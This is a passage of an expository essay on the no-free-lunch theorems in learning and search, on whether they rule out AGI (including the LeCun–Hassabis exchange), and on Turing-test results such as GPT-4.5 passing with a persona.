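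| Outputs at *a*, *b*, *c* | Continue predicts | Reverse predicts | Which rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Continue |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Reverse |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | both |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | both |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Reverse |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Continue |

Each rule is right on exactly four of the eight functions. The rows form four pairs, and the two rows in each pair agree at *a* and *b* and differ only at *c*. A learner has the same information in both rows of a pair, so it makes the same prediction in both and is right in exactly one.

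This argument holds for any rule. There are 16 possible rules, since a rule chooses 0 or 1 for each of the four pairs of outputs it might see, and all 16 score four out of eight, including the one that ignores the data and always predicts 1. The uniform average gives the function 1, 1, 0 as much weight as 1, 1, 1, so Continue scores no better than Reverse, though it looks more sensible because most people expect patterns to persist.

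*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count for *n* inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* observations. Each of the *n* − *m* unseen inputs can have any of the *k* outputs, so *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit the data. Fixing the output at one unseen input leaves the other *n* − *m* − 1 free, so *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) functions remain, which is 1/*k* of the total. Any prediction at that input is therefore right for exactly one in *k* of the functions that fit the data, the same success rate as a blind guess.

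In their example there are 19 inputs and 19 outputs, each numbered 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations. About 15 quintillion of them send 0 to 0, and exactly as many send it to 9, although almost anyone would guess that 0 goes to 0.

All learners also have the same distribution of scores across the possible labellings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal is tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. Each feature has two values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Once the learner has seen six, the other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts for them, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last.

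Wolpert's favourite illustration uses cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. The researcher holds back part of the data, tests each method on it, and adopts the one that does best. "Anti-cross-validation" adopts the one that does worst. The theorem covers both because both are fixed procedures for turning data into predictions, and they perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) concedes that it is hard to produce a function on which anti-cross-validation wins, and hard to imagine a scientist who would use it. He infers that scientists' preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about which functions occur in the world, and that nobody has yet managed to write this assumption down.

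### Search

A search algorithm starts without examples. It picks a point, learns the value there, and uses all the values found so far to pick the next point. The points might be delivery routes and the values their lengths. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two algorithms *A* and *B*, and any number *m* of evaluations,

Σ E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *B*),

where both sums run over all possible functions *f*, E stands for the expected value, and Φ is any score that one can compute from the values found, such as the shortest route so far.

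The eight functions can also describe a search in which *a*, *b* and *c* are closed boxes and the searcher wants to find a 1. The first box opened contains a 1 in four of the eight functions, whichever box it is. In two of the other four, the second box opened contains a 1, again whichever box it is. Every searcher has therefore found a 1 in six of the eight functions after two openings. No strategy for choosing the second box helps, because over all eight functions the contents of an open box carry no information about the closed ones. By the same theorem, an algorithm that always walks uphill is as good at finding low ground as one that walks downhill, when performance is averaged uniformly over all functions.

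Two algorithms can perform equally well on average even if one wins less often but by larger margins. For example, one might beat the other by ten points on a single function and lose by one point on each of ten others. Wolpert and Macready showed that algorithms can differ in this way, and Wolpert has speculated that such differences might one day give a reason to prefer cross-validation.

### Failure without an average

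Textbooks usually give a weaker theorem: for every learner there is a task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. For example, Continue fails on 0, 0, 1 and Reverse succeeds. We can find such a task for any learner whose examples are fixed in advance by working out what it would predict and choosing a target function with the opposite output. A second learner that always answers with that function, whatever the data, succeeds. This argument doesn't need a uniform average, because the target function only has to be possible, however unlikely.

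When the examples are a random sample, nobody knows beforehand which inputs will stay unseen, so the proof takes one more step. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the version in a standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, in which the sample covers at most half of the inputs. For any learner, there is then a task on which its expected error over all inputs is at least a quarter, while another learner makes no errors on that task. At least half of the inputs are unseen, and by the earlier count the learner gets half of those wrong on average over all functions, so its average error is at least a quarter. Its error cannot be below that average on every function, so it must be a quarter or more on at least one. The proof uses the average only to show that such a function exists, so the conclusion holds whatever weight anyone gives that function.

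The bound gets worse as the number of possible inputs grows. If a learner has 1,000 examples and there are a million equally likely inputs, at least 99.9% of the inputs are unseen, and on some task the learner will be wrong at least 49.95% of the time. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the limiting result that, for any learner and any sample size, there are tasks with perfectly consistent labels on which the error is arbitrarily close to 50%. Other theorems guarantee that certain methods approach the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows without limit. These results are compatible because the guarantee concerns the limit, and nobody can say in advance how many examples a given task will need.

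In these proofs, the second learner may be right only by coincidence. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves stronger results in a setting where the learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each digit before it appears. In the simplest version, the learner succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every learner then has an "evil twin" that always predicts the opposite, and the two never succeed on the same sequence.

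One can also improve on any learner. Given a sequence on which it fails, one can build a second learner that predicts this sequence as long as the digits match it and copies the first learner after the first mismatch. The second learner succeeds on every sequence the first does, and also on this one. Some learners are therefore strictly better than others, contrary to the popular reading of the theorems, although none is best.

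Belot also shows that any given learner fails on far more sequences than it masters. After a successful learner's last mistake, the rest of the sequence is exactly what it predicts, so the finite stretch up to that mistake determines everything that follows. We can number all finite stretches 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that nobody can number all infinite sequences this way. In this sense, a given learner can master only a vanishingly small minority of sequences. Belot reaches similar conclusions for more lenient standards of success, and for computer programs that face only sequences a computer could generate, though there he needs subtler measures of size. All of these results concern how many sequences defeat a given learner, not how often anyone will meet one.

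### The conditions

Suppose the eight functions are weighted unequally, with 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 each getting a quarter of the weight and the other six getting a twelfth each. Continue is then right two-thirds of the time and Reverse one-third. If the extra weight moves to 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0, Reverse is right two-thirds of the time instead. To choose between them, one has to know in which direction the world departs from the uniform average, not just that it does.

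Wolpert and Macready also show that algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible weightings of the functions, and conclude that the uniform case is typical. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that an even average over weightings needs a justification as much as an even average over functions does. They also agree with earlier critics that weighting all functions equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since after a million 1s in a row the next digit would still be equally likely to be 0 or 1. They think the burden of proof is on Wolpert to justify his weighting, not on people who use standard methods.

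In 2020, at least, Wolpert treated the uniform weighting as a tool for proving things, not as a description of the world. He wrote that the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating it. That seems right, but without the claim that the weighting describes the world, the theorems give no reason to think that learning methods perform equally well in practice.

**The theorems cover only unseen inputs.** If the test also includes inputs the learner has already seen, remembering their outputs raises its score. With three inputs, two of them already seen, a learner that repeats the outputs it saw gets 2.5 out of 3 right on average, and one that contradicts them gets 0.5. Including seen inputs matters less when there are many possible inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound for inputs with 40 yes-or-no features. If all combinations are equally likely and the learner has seen fewer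 than a million examples, the expected difference between the scores with and without seen inputs is at most about one in a million.

If near misses are penalized less than bad ones, instead of every prediction being scored only as right or wrong, a cautious guess can do better on average. Suppose the outputs are 0, 1 or 2, and the penalty is the square of the distance from the truth. On a uniform average, a learner that always guesses 1 has a penalty of 2/3 per prediction, and one that always guesses 0 has a penalty of 5/3. Wolpert's companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), covers the differences that do exist between learners.

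Wolpert and Macready count only visits to new points. A searcher that opens box *a* twice finds a 1 in four of the eight functions, while one that opens two different boxes finds it in six. Many practical algorithms return to old points, so they can do worse than a version that remembers those points and avoids them. The theorem also leaves out computing time, so an algorithm that takes a second to make each choice counts as equal to one that takes a year.

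The search theorem also holds over a smaller set of equally weighted functions if the set is **closed under permutation**, meaning that shuffling the outputs among the inputs never produces a function outside it. The functions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form such a set. Every searcher finds the 1 at the first opening for one of the three functions, and by the second opening for two. Without (0, 0, 1), the set is no longer closed, and a searcher who starts with box *c* wastes a turn because that box never holds the 1. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that closure is necessary as well as sufficient.

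The no-free-lunch result needs a stricter condition for learning than for search. A learner that uses the fact that exactly one of the three outputs is a 1 can work out *c* from *a* and *b*. It is right in all three cases, and a learner that always predicts the opposite is wrong in all three, even though all searchers tie on the same closed set.

### Champions and their opponents

Wolpert and Macready later found an exception that holds even under equal weighting. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* concerns self-play, in which a program practises a game against a partner it controls, then sends a "champion" to face an opponent who may make the most damaging reply. Suppose the champion has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every combination gives the champion a score of either ½ or 1, so there are 16 possible score tables. Each move is worth only the lower of its two scores,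 because the opponent will pick the reply that produces it.

The program has tried one reply to each move in practice games. The first move scored ½ and the second scored 1. The first is therefore worth ½ whatever the untried reply would score. The second is worth ½ in half of the tables still possible and 1 in the other half, which averages ¾. Over all 16 tables, a program that chooses the move that did better in practice scores 11/16 on average, and one that chooses the move that did worse scores 9/16.

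This free lunch exists because the score depends both on the values found during practice and on the opponent's best reply, which the program may never have tried. Weighting all payoff tables equally also doesn't weight all worst payoffs equally, since a given move has a worst payoff of ½ in 12 of the 16 tables.

Wolpert and Macready prove only that the better program does better on average across payoff tables, though in places they write as if it did at least as well on every table. For example, if payoffs can be 1, 2 or 3, a move that yielded 3 in practice may allow an untried reply that yields 1, while a move that yielded 2 may never yield less. They also find that the original theorem still applies to typical biological coevolution, where species adapt to one another and no champion goes on to a final match, as long as the same situation never recurs.

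### Methods that need a model

Continue and Reverse take only data. Many standard methods also need a model, meaning a set of candidate rules that somebody supplies beforehand. Sterkenburg and Grünwald base their reading of the theorems on this difference. They argue that the theorems concern "data-only" methods and, without the uniform average, show that no such method does well in every situation where some other data-only method does. Every data-only method must contain prior information, also called inductive bias, that suits some situations and not others. A method that needs a model gets this information from its user, so one should judge it by how well it does with the model it has.

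On that test, methods differ a great deal. Empirical risk minimisation picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the examples. If the examples are independent draws from the same source as the future cases, the chosen candidate's expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln *N* / 2*n*), where *N* is the number of candidates and *n* the number of examples. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this bound is less than two percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the candidate with the most errors, comes just as close to the worst candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue similarly that cross-validation approaches the best of the methods it compares, while anti-cross-validation approaches the worst.

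Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how the two methods can tie on a uniform average even though this guarantee holds for every target function. When there are vastly more inputs than examples, and all functions count equally, we should expect every candidate to be wrong about half the time. The best and worst candidates are then nearly the same, so it makes no difference which one a method finds. Anti-cross-validation can beat cross-validation under these conditions only if all the candidates are close to useless.

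None of this shows why anyone should trust the model. People usually choose a model because similar ones have worked before, but past success is a reason only if new problems resemble old ones. Ebtekar and colleagues make this difficulty precise by treating each past problem as a single data point. Learning from experience which assumptions to make then becomes another learning problem, and the same count applies to it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that their defence does not answer this question, which they regard as David Hume's old problem of induction rather than a new one about machines.

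Sterkenburg and Grünwald's division between method and model is also less clear for neural networks. A large network can represent almost any function, so the set of candidates excludes very little. The preference for some answers over others seems to come largely from the training procedure, which tends to settle on comparatively simple solutions among the billions that fit the examples equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this, and base their argument on methods such as cross-validation, where the method can be separated from the model.

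## Whether no free lunch rules out a machine better than people at everything

Some people take the no-free-lunch theorems to show that AGI is impossible. The argument comes in several forms, but it needs three premises.

1. AGI would have to be better than people at everything.
2. "Everything" includes every logically possible task.
3. No learner is better than another at every logically possible task.

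People are learners too, so it would follow that no machine could be AGI. (Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also call AGI mathematically impossible, but they argue from the complexity of the human mind, not from these theorems.)

The third premise is true under the conditions of Wolpert's theorem. Any two learners have the same average score over all functions, so a machine that does better than people on one function must do worse on another. Wolpert applies the theorem to people too. He treats a scientist with a fixed set of favourite methods as a learning algorithm, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer that scientist's hypothesis to anyone else's.

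We should be suspicious of this argument, because it also works against things that plainly exist. Some logically possible function maps every set of symptoms to an illness other than the one an experienced doctor would expect. A toddler guessing at random does better than the doctor on that function. So the doctor is not better than the toddler at every logically possible task, but nobody concludes that medical training is impossible.

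The first premise is stricter than most definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people only at "most" work. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Demis Hassabis takes AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Being better at everything is also impossible because on some tasks the most a machine can do is tie. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, and nobody can predict the numbers in a fair lottery. A more sensible requirement is a machine that is at least as good as people at everything and better at a good deal of it. The theorem still applies to such a machine, since a gain on one logically possible function means a loss on another. The argument therefore depends on the second premise.

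### Three readings of "everything"

"Everything" might mean all logically possible functions, all the tasks that arise in our world, or all the tasks that people do or value.

If "everything" means all logically possible functions, AGI is impossible, and prior information doesn't help. In the example with eight functions, suppose the two constant functions, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, have a weight of 30% each and the other six share the remaining 40% equally. Continue, the rule that predicts a repeated output will repeat again, is right on both constant functions and on two of the other six, or about 73% of the time. Reverse, which predicts the opposite, is right about 27% of the time. A rule that always predicts 1 is still right half the time.

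But Reverse still gets 0, 0, 1 right where Continue gets it wrong. The new weights make the functions that suit Continue more common, but it still gets only the same four right. However much a machine knows about the world, and however well it is engineered, people would beat it on some logically possible functions. This seems unimportant, because most of these functions resemble a spam filter's task in a world where a coin toss decides whether each email is spam.

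The tasks that arise in our world don't form the complete, equally weighted set that the theorem requires. Any given machine may still fail at some of them. For example, somebody could run a copy of a machine that predicts binary digits and always write down the digit it doesn't predict. A person who guessed by tossing a coin would then beat the machine, until the machine started tossing coins too. People also have private information, such as what they ate for breakfast, which a machine can only guess unless somebody tells it. So a machine may never be as good as people at everything that arises, but for reasons unrelated to no free lunch.

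Most definitions of AGI concern the tasks that people do or value, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is better than people at these either. People could learn these tasks, so the tasks must have some structure that a learner can use. Majumdar objects that restricting the tasks makes a claim of AGI empty. An unrestricted class of problems includes some that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Once someone restricts the class, in Majumdar's view, the restriction "carries all the substantive content". But a restricted claim can still be informative, just as an employer can learn a good deal about a driver from a licence that covers only lorries.

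The argument seems convincing only because "everything" changes meaning. People who expect AGI to be better at everything usually mean human work, while the theorem is about all logically possible functions.

### Questions that settle their own answers

Some tasks are not learning problems in the theorems' sense. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, distinguish deduction, which derives results from given premises, from induction, which goes beyond what anyone has observed. The theorems for learning are about induction, and apply when several functions fit everything the learner knows and it has to guess which is true.

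The rules of arithmetic determine every product, so 37 times 48 must be 1,776. Multiplication would be a learning problem for someone who had seen a few hundred products but never the rules, because the next product could be anything. A calculator uses the rules, so it can beat every person at every multiplication that fits in its memory without contradicting any no free lunch theorem.

Chess is similar in that its rules determine which moves are best, but players lack the time to work them out. Strong players rely on hunches from experience, which can mislead, about which moves deserve attention. Prior information therefore affects how quickly a player finds a good move, but not which moves are good. Much professional work mixes deduction and induction. An accountant can deduce the tax due once the figures are settled, but has to judge from experience which of a client's figures look wrong.

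### Starting from nothing

For tasks that do involve guessing, the theorem means that a learner with no prior information predicts unseen cases at random, because it treats every function that fits its examples as equally likely. When there are two possible answers, it is right half the time on average. This is true even in our orderly world, because random guesses don't improve when there is a pattern to find.

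A learner also cannot acquire its first assumptions from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in a huge population is born with a fixed function that maps each of 19 numbers to one of the same 19. Each day, the creatures receive one number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors return those three correctly. But if every function was equally common in the first population, only one survivor in 19 gets through a fourth day with a new number, which is no better than chance. Selection improves later performance only if some functions were already more common than others in the first population. They suggest that real evolution may have started with such a bias because molecules form simple arrangements more often than complicated ones.

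A machine that learns everything from nothing is impossible, but people don't learn that way either. They start with what evolution gave them and add upbringing, education and culture. Majumdar concludes that humans are not general in any formal sense, because their competence reflects a narrow range of surroundings. If that is right, a machine can match people without being general in that sense, but it needs prior information that suits the same tasks at least as well.

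### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

One candidate for such prior information is a preference for simple explanations, often called Occam's razor. Making this exact requires a definition of simplicity. The **Kolmogorov complexity** of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, such as "print 1 a million times". The record of a million coin tosses probably has no program much shorter than the record itself. One can write a function as the list of its outputs, so functions have a complexity too.

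Almost all strings are complex. Fewer than 2^(*n*−*k*+1) programs have a length of *n* − *k* bits or less, and each prints at most one string. There are 2^*n* strings of length *n*, so the share that a program can shorten by *k* bits or more is less than 2^(1−*k*). For example, fewer than one in 500,000 strings of any given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A uniform average over all functions is therefore almost entirely an average over functions with no useful pattern. This explains why learning fails on such an average, and why the failure is little evidence about problems that do have patterns.

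In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a different weighting, the **universal prior**. The weight of a string is the probability that a computer's output begins with that string when its program is an endless series of coin tosses. A program of *ℓ* bits comes up with probability 2^(−*ℓ*), so each program gets 1,024 times the weight of one that is ten bits longer. To predict the next digit of a sequence, Solomonoff's method discards every program whose output contradicts the digits so far and combines the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights.

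Solomonoff's method has a guaranteed limit on how much worse it can do than a rival predictor. Each prediction receives a penalty of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. The penalty is one bit for an even guess and about ten bits if the predictor gave the outcome one chance in a thousand. If a rival predictor has a program of 500 bits, the total penalty of Solomonoff's method exceeds the rival's by at most 500 bits, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.0005 bits each. But nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will never produce any more output.

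Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, proved that some learner has an average error below one half when this universal prior replaces the theorem's uniform average. The learner has seen the labels, each 0 or 1, of all but *k* inputs. If every label so far is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise it gives whichever constant answer has the lower expected error, which is at most one half. The function that is 1 everywhere has a short program, so its weight stays above a fixed positive amount however many inputs there are. The programs for other functions that match the 1s seen so far must specify where the run of 1s breaks, and the weights of those functions shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With enough inputs, the learner's average error is therefore below one half.

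They admit that this result is "extremely weak", since the gain may be tiny. They get a more useful result for a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its examples. Suppose the true function has complexity *K* and the learner has seen a small, well-chosen share *θ* of the *n* inputs. Its error on the rest is then at most about 2*K*/(*θn*), apart from some constants. If the function has a complexity of 500 bits and the learner has seen 10% of a million inputs, this bound is about 1%, though the constants could roughly double it.

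The examples must be well chosen because simplicity can also mislead. In one of their cases, the inputs are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings sees only the label 0. It will probably settle on "always 0" and then get the other eight wrong. With randomly chosen examples, the learner would very likely have found the rule.

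### Simple data and simple networks

Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, so in practice it matters whether real problems are simple and whether real systems prefer simple answers. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested both in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*.

The researchers trained neural networks to predict the labels in tables from several fields and in two collections of small photographs. A network that predicts labels well can be used to compress them, since labels it gives a high probability take fewer bits to record. Even with the size of the network included, most of the label sets took up far less space than a plain list, which would almost never happen with random labels.

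They then took networks designed for images and gave them unrelated data, such as records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turning each column of a table into one pixel. The networks still predicted well, even though their built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels were useless here. The researchers calculated how well a network should do on new cases, using only its fit to the training examples and how far they could compress it. This calculation accounted for most of the network's actual performance.

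Another experiment measured the probabilities that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, gave to number sequences. The researchers generated the sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, much as it does under the universal prior. The largest version of GPT-3 gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

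GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers also generated ten-digit strings of 0s and 1s with untrained copies of its predecessor, GPT-2, whose internal settings were random. Strings that repeat a short pattern came up far more often than they would if every string were equally likely, so part of the preference exists before training. Trained copies showed a stronger preference.

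*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) covers all 2^128 functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. A preference for simplicity gives no advantage on average across all of them, as Wolpert's theorem requires. But on the simpler functions, both a neural network and a learner that considers only simple hypotheses do better than chance.

These experiments are better evidence about the tasks people value than about the world in general. Researchers collect data because they expect to find a pattern in it, so they don't publish benchmarks of random data such as lottery draws. This selection matters little here because most definitions of AGI also concern tasks that people have selected. The GPT-2 test is also limited because its sequences were very short and a preference for repetition is only a small part of what Occam's razor usually means.

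### Whether simplicity is an assumption about the world

A critic can reply that this replaces one assumption with another. The universal prior works well only if functions with short programs are more likely to occur in the world, and nobody can prove that they are. Past success cannot prove it either, because of Hume's problem of induction. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge this, but answer that the alternative of treating every possibility as equally likely is "misguided" in the real world.

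Lattimore and Hutter also concede that a preference for simplicity is a bias, but they call it a universal one because it favours no particular kind of structure. But whether it favours one depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Someone could design a language whose shortest command prints 0, 0, 1, and in that language Reverse would follow Occam's razor. The choice of language matters less for long strings, because a translator of fixed length can turn programs in one language into programs in another. For short strings, the translator may be longer than anything it translates, and a suitable language can then make any function the simplest.

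Ebtekar and colleagues take this objection seriously. They point out that one can describe any preference as a preference for simplicity in some language, and they propose replacing simplicity with accessibility. Information is accessible if a short instruction can retrieve it, given everything the learner already has. *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can fetch the full text with one line of code. Next year's sports results are not accessible to anyone. The researchers' version of Solomonoff's method favours programs that are short for a learner with access to a given store of information, which may include every programming language in use.

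They prove that a rival's total advantage over this method, in bits, is at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the store lacks, plus a constant. They also prove that no short program can create such information, even with random numbers.

If such a method had access to everything people know, people could not predict much better than it did on any subject, except by using information it lacked, such as what the woman ate for breakfast. No free lunch therefore doesn't rule out a predictor that almost matches people at everything. The method needs unlimited computing time, so it isn't a practical way to build one, and the proof covers only prediction rather than action.

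Why the future should be predictable from the present remains an open question, and I doubt that any theorem could settle it. But it matters less to the impossibility argument than it seems to, because if the world lost the kinds of patterns people rely on, people would fail along with the machine. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also defend a local view of induction, in which learning doesn't need one general assumption that the world suits it. A forecaster can rely on assumptions about weather and a doctor on assumptions about disease, and a machine that did both jobs could rely on both.

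### Where today's models get their prior information

The experiment with untrained networks suggests that part of a model's prior information comes from its design. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and others that helps explain why. A disproportionate share of a large network's possible settings compute functions that a much smaller network could also compute. A search that happens to find settings that fit the examples is therefore likely to find a comparatively simple function. It is still unknown whether this bias toward simplicity extends to every function that a short program can compute.

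Researchers disagree about how much the training procedure adds. Goldblum and colleagues think it adds little, because networks can also generalise well when researchers find their settings by quite different methods. But they saw a limit in the design of 2024 language models, which used a bounded amount of computation on each input and so could not carry out many simple algorithms that need more steps.

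A trained model also has whatever it retains from its data. A language model's data is mostly text that people wrote, so the model picks up many human assumptions about what tends to follow what. These assumptions let it learn a new task from a few examples in a user's request, which would be impossible if it treated all continuations as equally likely. Real data isn't always necessary. Grau-Moya and colleagues, whose work Ebtekar's paper describes, trained a network on the output of randomly generated programs so that it would approximate Solomonoff's method.

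So models and people share some prior information, but each also has some that the other lacks. A model may have read more medical papers than any doctor could, while a mechanic knows how a rusted bolt feels just before it gives. Finding out which does better at a given job requires testing.

### LeCun, Hassabis and specialisation

In December 2025 two prominent researchers argued about these questions in public. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". According to Fast Company (2025), he said people seem general to themselves because they consider only the problems they can imagine, and there are many they cannot. He added that there are "lots of mathematical arguments for this". His favourite example was chess. He thinks people are terrible at it because they cannot remember and explore enough positions.

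The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports Hassabis's reply on social media. Hassabis wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that no free lunch forces any finite system to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, in the sense that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) can run any program. He thinks brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also found it amazing that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess at all.

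The comparison with a Turing machine is the weaker part of Hassabis's answer. An old home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, but it would be no good at learning. Finding the right program from a few examples is much harder than running it, and the theorems are about finding it. His concession that a general system must suit the problems it actually meets is stronger, because with it his claim no longer conflicts with the theorems.

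LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they confused the two ideas and argue that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains resemble Turing machines, which they think is far from obvious, they argue that finite memory, time and attention limit people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, is good at chess only by human standards.

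By then the two sides agreed on the mathematics, and their remaining dispute was largely about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues call definitions of AGI based on human abilities inconsistent, because human abilities are not truly general. But "general" can describe a broad range with limits, as it does in the name of a general hospital, which doesn't treat horses. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that taking humans as the model of generality leads researchers to aim too low. That is a fair reason to choose a different goal, but it doesn't show that the old one is impossible.

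They also argue that AI should specialise, with different systems for folding proteins and folding laundry, for example. They take no free lunch to mean that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its problem. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They point to AlphaFold, which succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins because it was designed for that task. Training one network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them.

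The theorem does not favor specialists, because a specialist does no better than any other learner when averaged over all possible functions. The point about energy holds only if every task needs its own supply. A short program for multiplication, for example, solves infinitely many problems. Or suppose a learner has 100 units of energy and faces 100 tasks that each take 10 units to learn separately. It can learn only ten of them. But if spending 60 units on reading and reasoning reduces the energy needed for each task to 0.4 units, it can learn all 100. How much real tasks have in common is an empirical question, and the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that they share a good deal.

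Most definitions of AGI compare it with people. A protein specialist may well always beat an equally expensive generalist at proteins, but a generalist could come second to AlphaFold and still be far better than any biologist working by hand. A single system could also contain many specialists and choose among them. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this when they say that a broad system might match a specialist by specialising internally. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that the choosing needn't be difficult. If a system picked the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 held-out cases, the winner's error on new cases would, with 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error.

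Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with **superhuman adaptable intelligence**, which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and should also be able to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. Such a system must be able to learn whatever is required, but it needn't be good at everything at once. Their goal still includes a machine that could become better than people at any human task, so they evidently don't think that no free lunch rules one out.

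They would measure a system by how fast it acquires new skills, which they consider more practical than testing an endless list of abilities. But speed also has to be measured on particular tasks, and it depends on what the system already knows. A system that has studied a million chess games will pick up a variant of chess very quickly, even if it generally learns slowly. They leave open which tasks outside the human range count as useful, and regard that choice as largely separate from their argument. If one system learns chess faster and another learns Finnish faster, though, somebody has to decide how much each skill matters before calling either system more adaptable.

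## Tests a system either passes or fails

AGI could be defined by a single task that seems to require many abilities at once. A machine that completed the task would count as general, and one that failed would not, so nobody would have to decide how much skill at chess should count relative to skill at Finnish. Researchers have proposed such tests since 1950. They all assumed that a machine without general ability could not pass, and most did so long before anyone had built a machine that came close to passing.

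### Turing's imitation game

In Alan Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing expected the questions to cover almost any field of human endeavour, so the interrogator might identify a machine by a gap in its abilities. He also forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People often quote this figure as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the forecast is separate from the test.

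*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known pass. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in studies. The interrogator saw a split screen, with a person in one half and a program in the other, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The results cover 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human, so 50% means interrogators could not tell the difference.

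| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of written instructions for the model to act as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who never ends a sentence with a full stop, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included as a check because a score near 50% could mean that the interrogators were guessing. If they were, ELIZA would have scored about 50% too.

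Undergraduates picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real fellow student in 69% of games when it had the persona and 28% when it didn't, though its abilities were the same in both cases. Jones and Bergen think it doesn't matter whether the model or the people who wrote the instructions deserve the credit, since a developer could train a model to behave that way permanently. That is a fair answer if the question is whether machines can pass for people. But the test is an unreliable measure of general ability, because advice about punctuation helped turn a clear failure into a clear pass.

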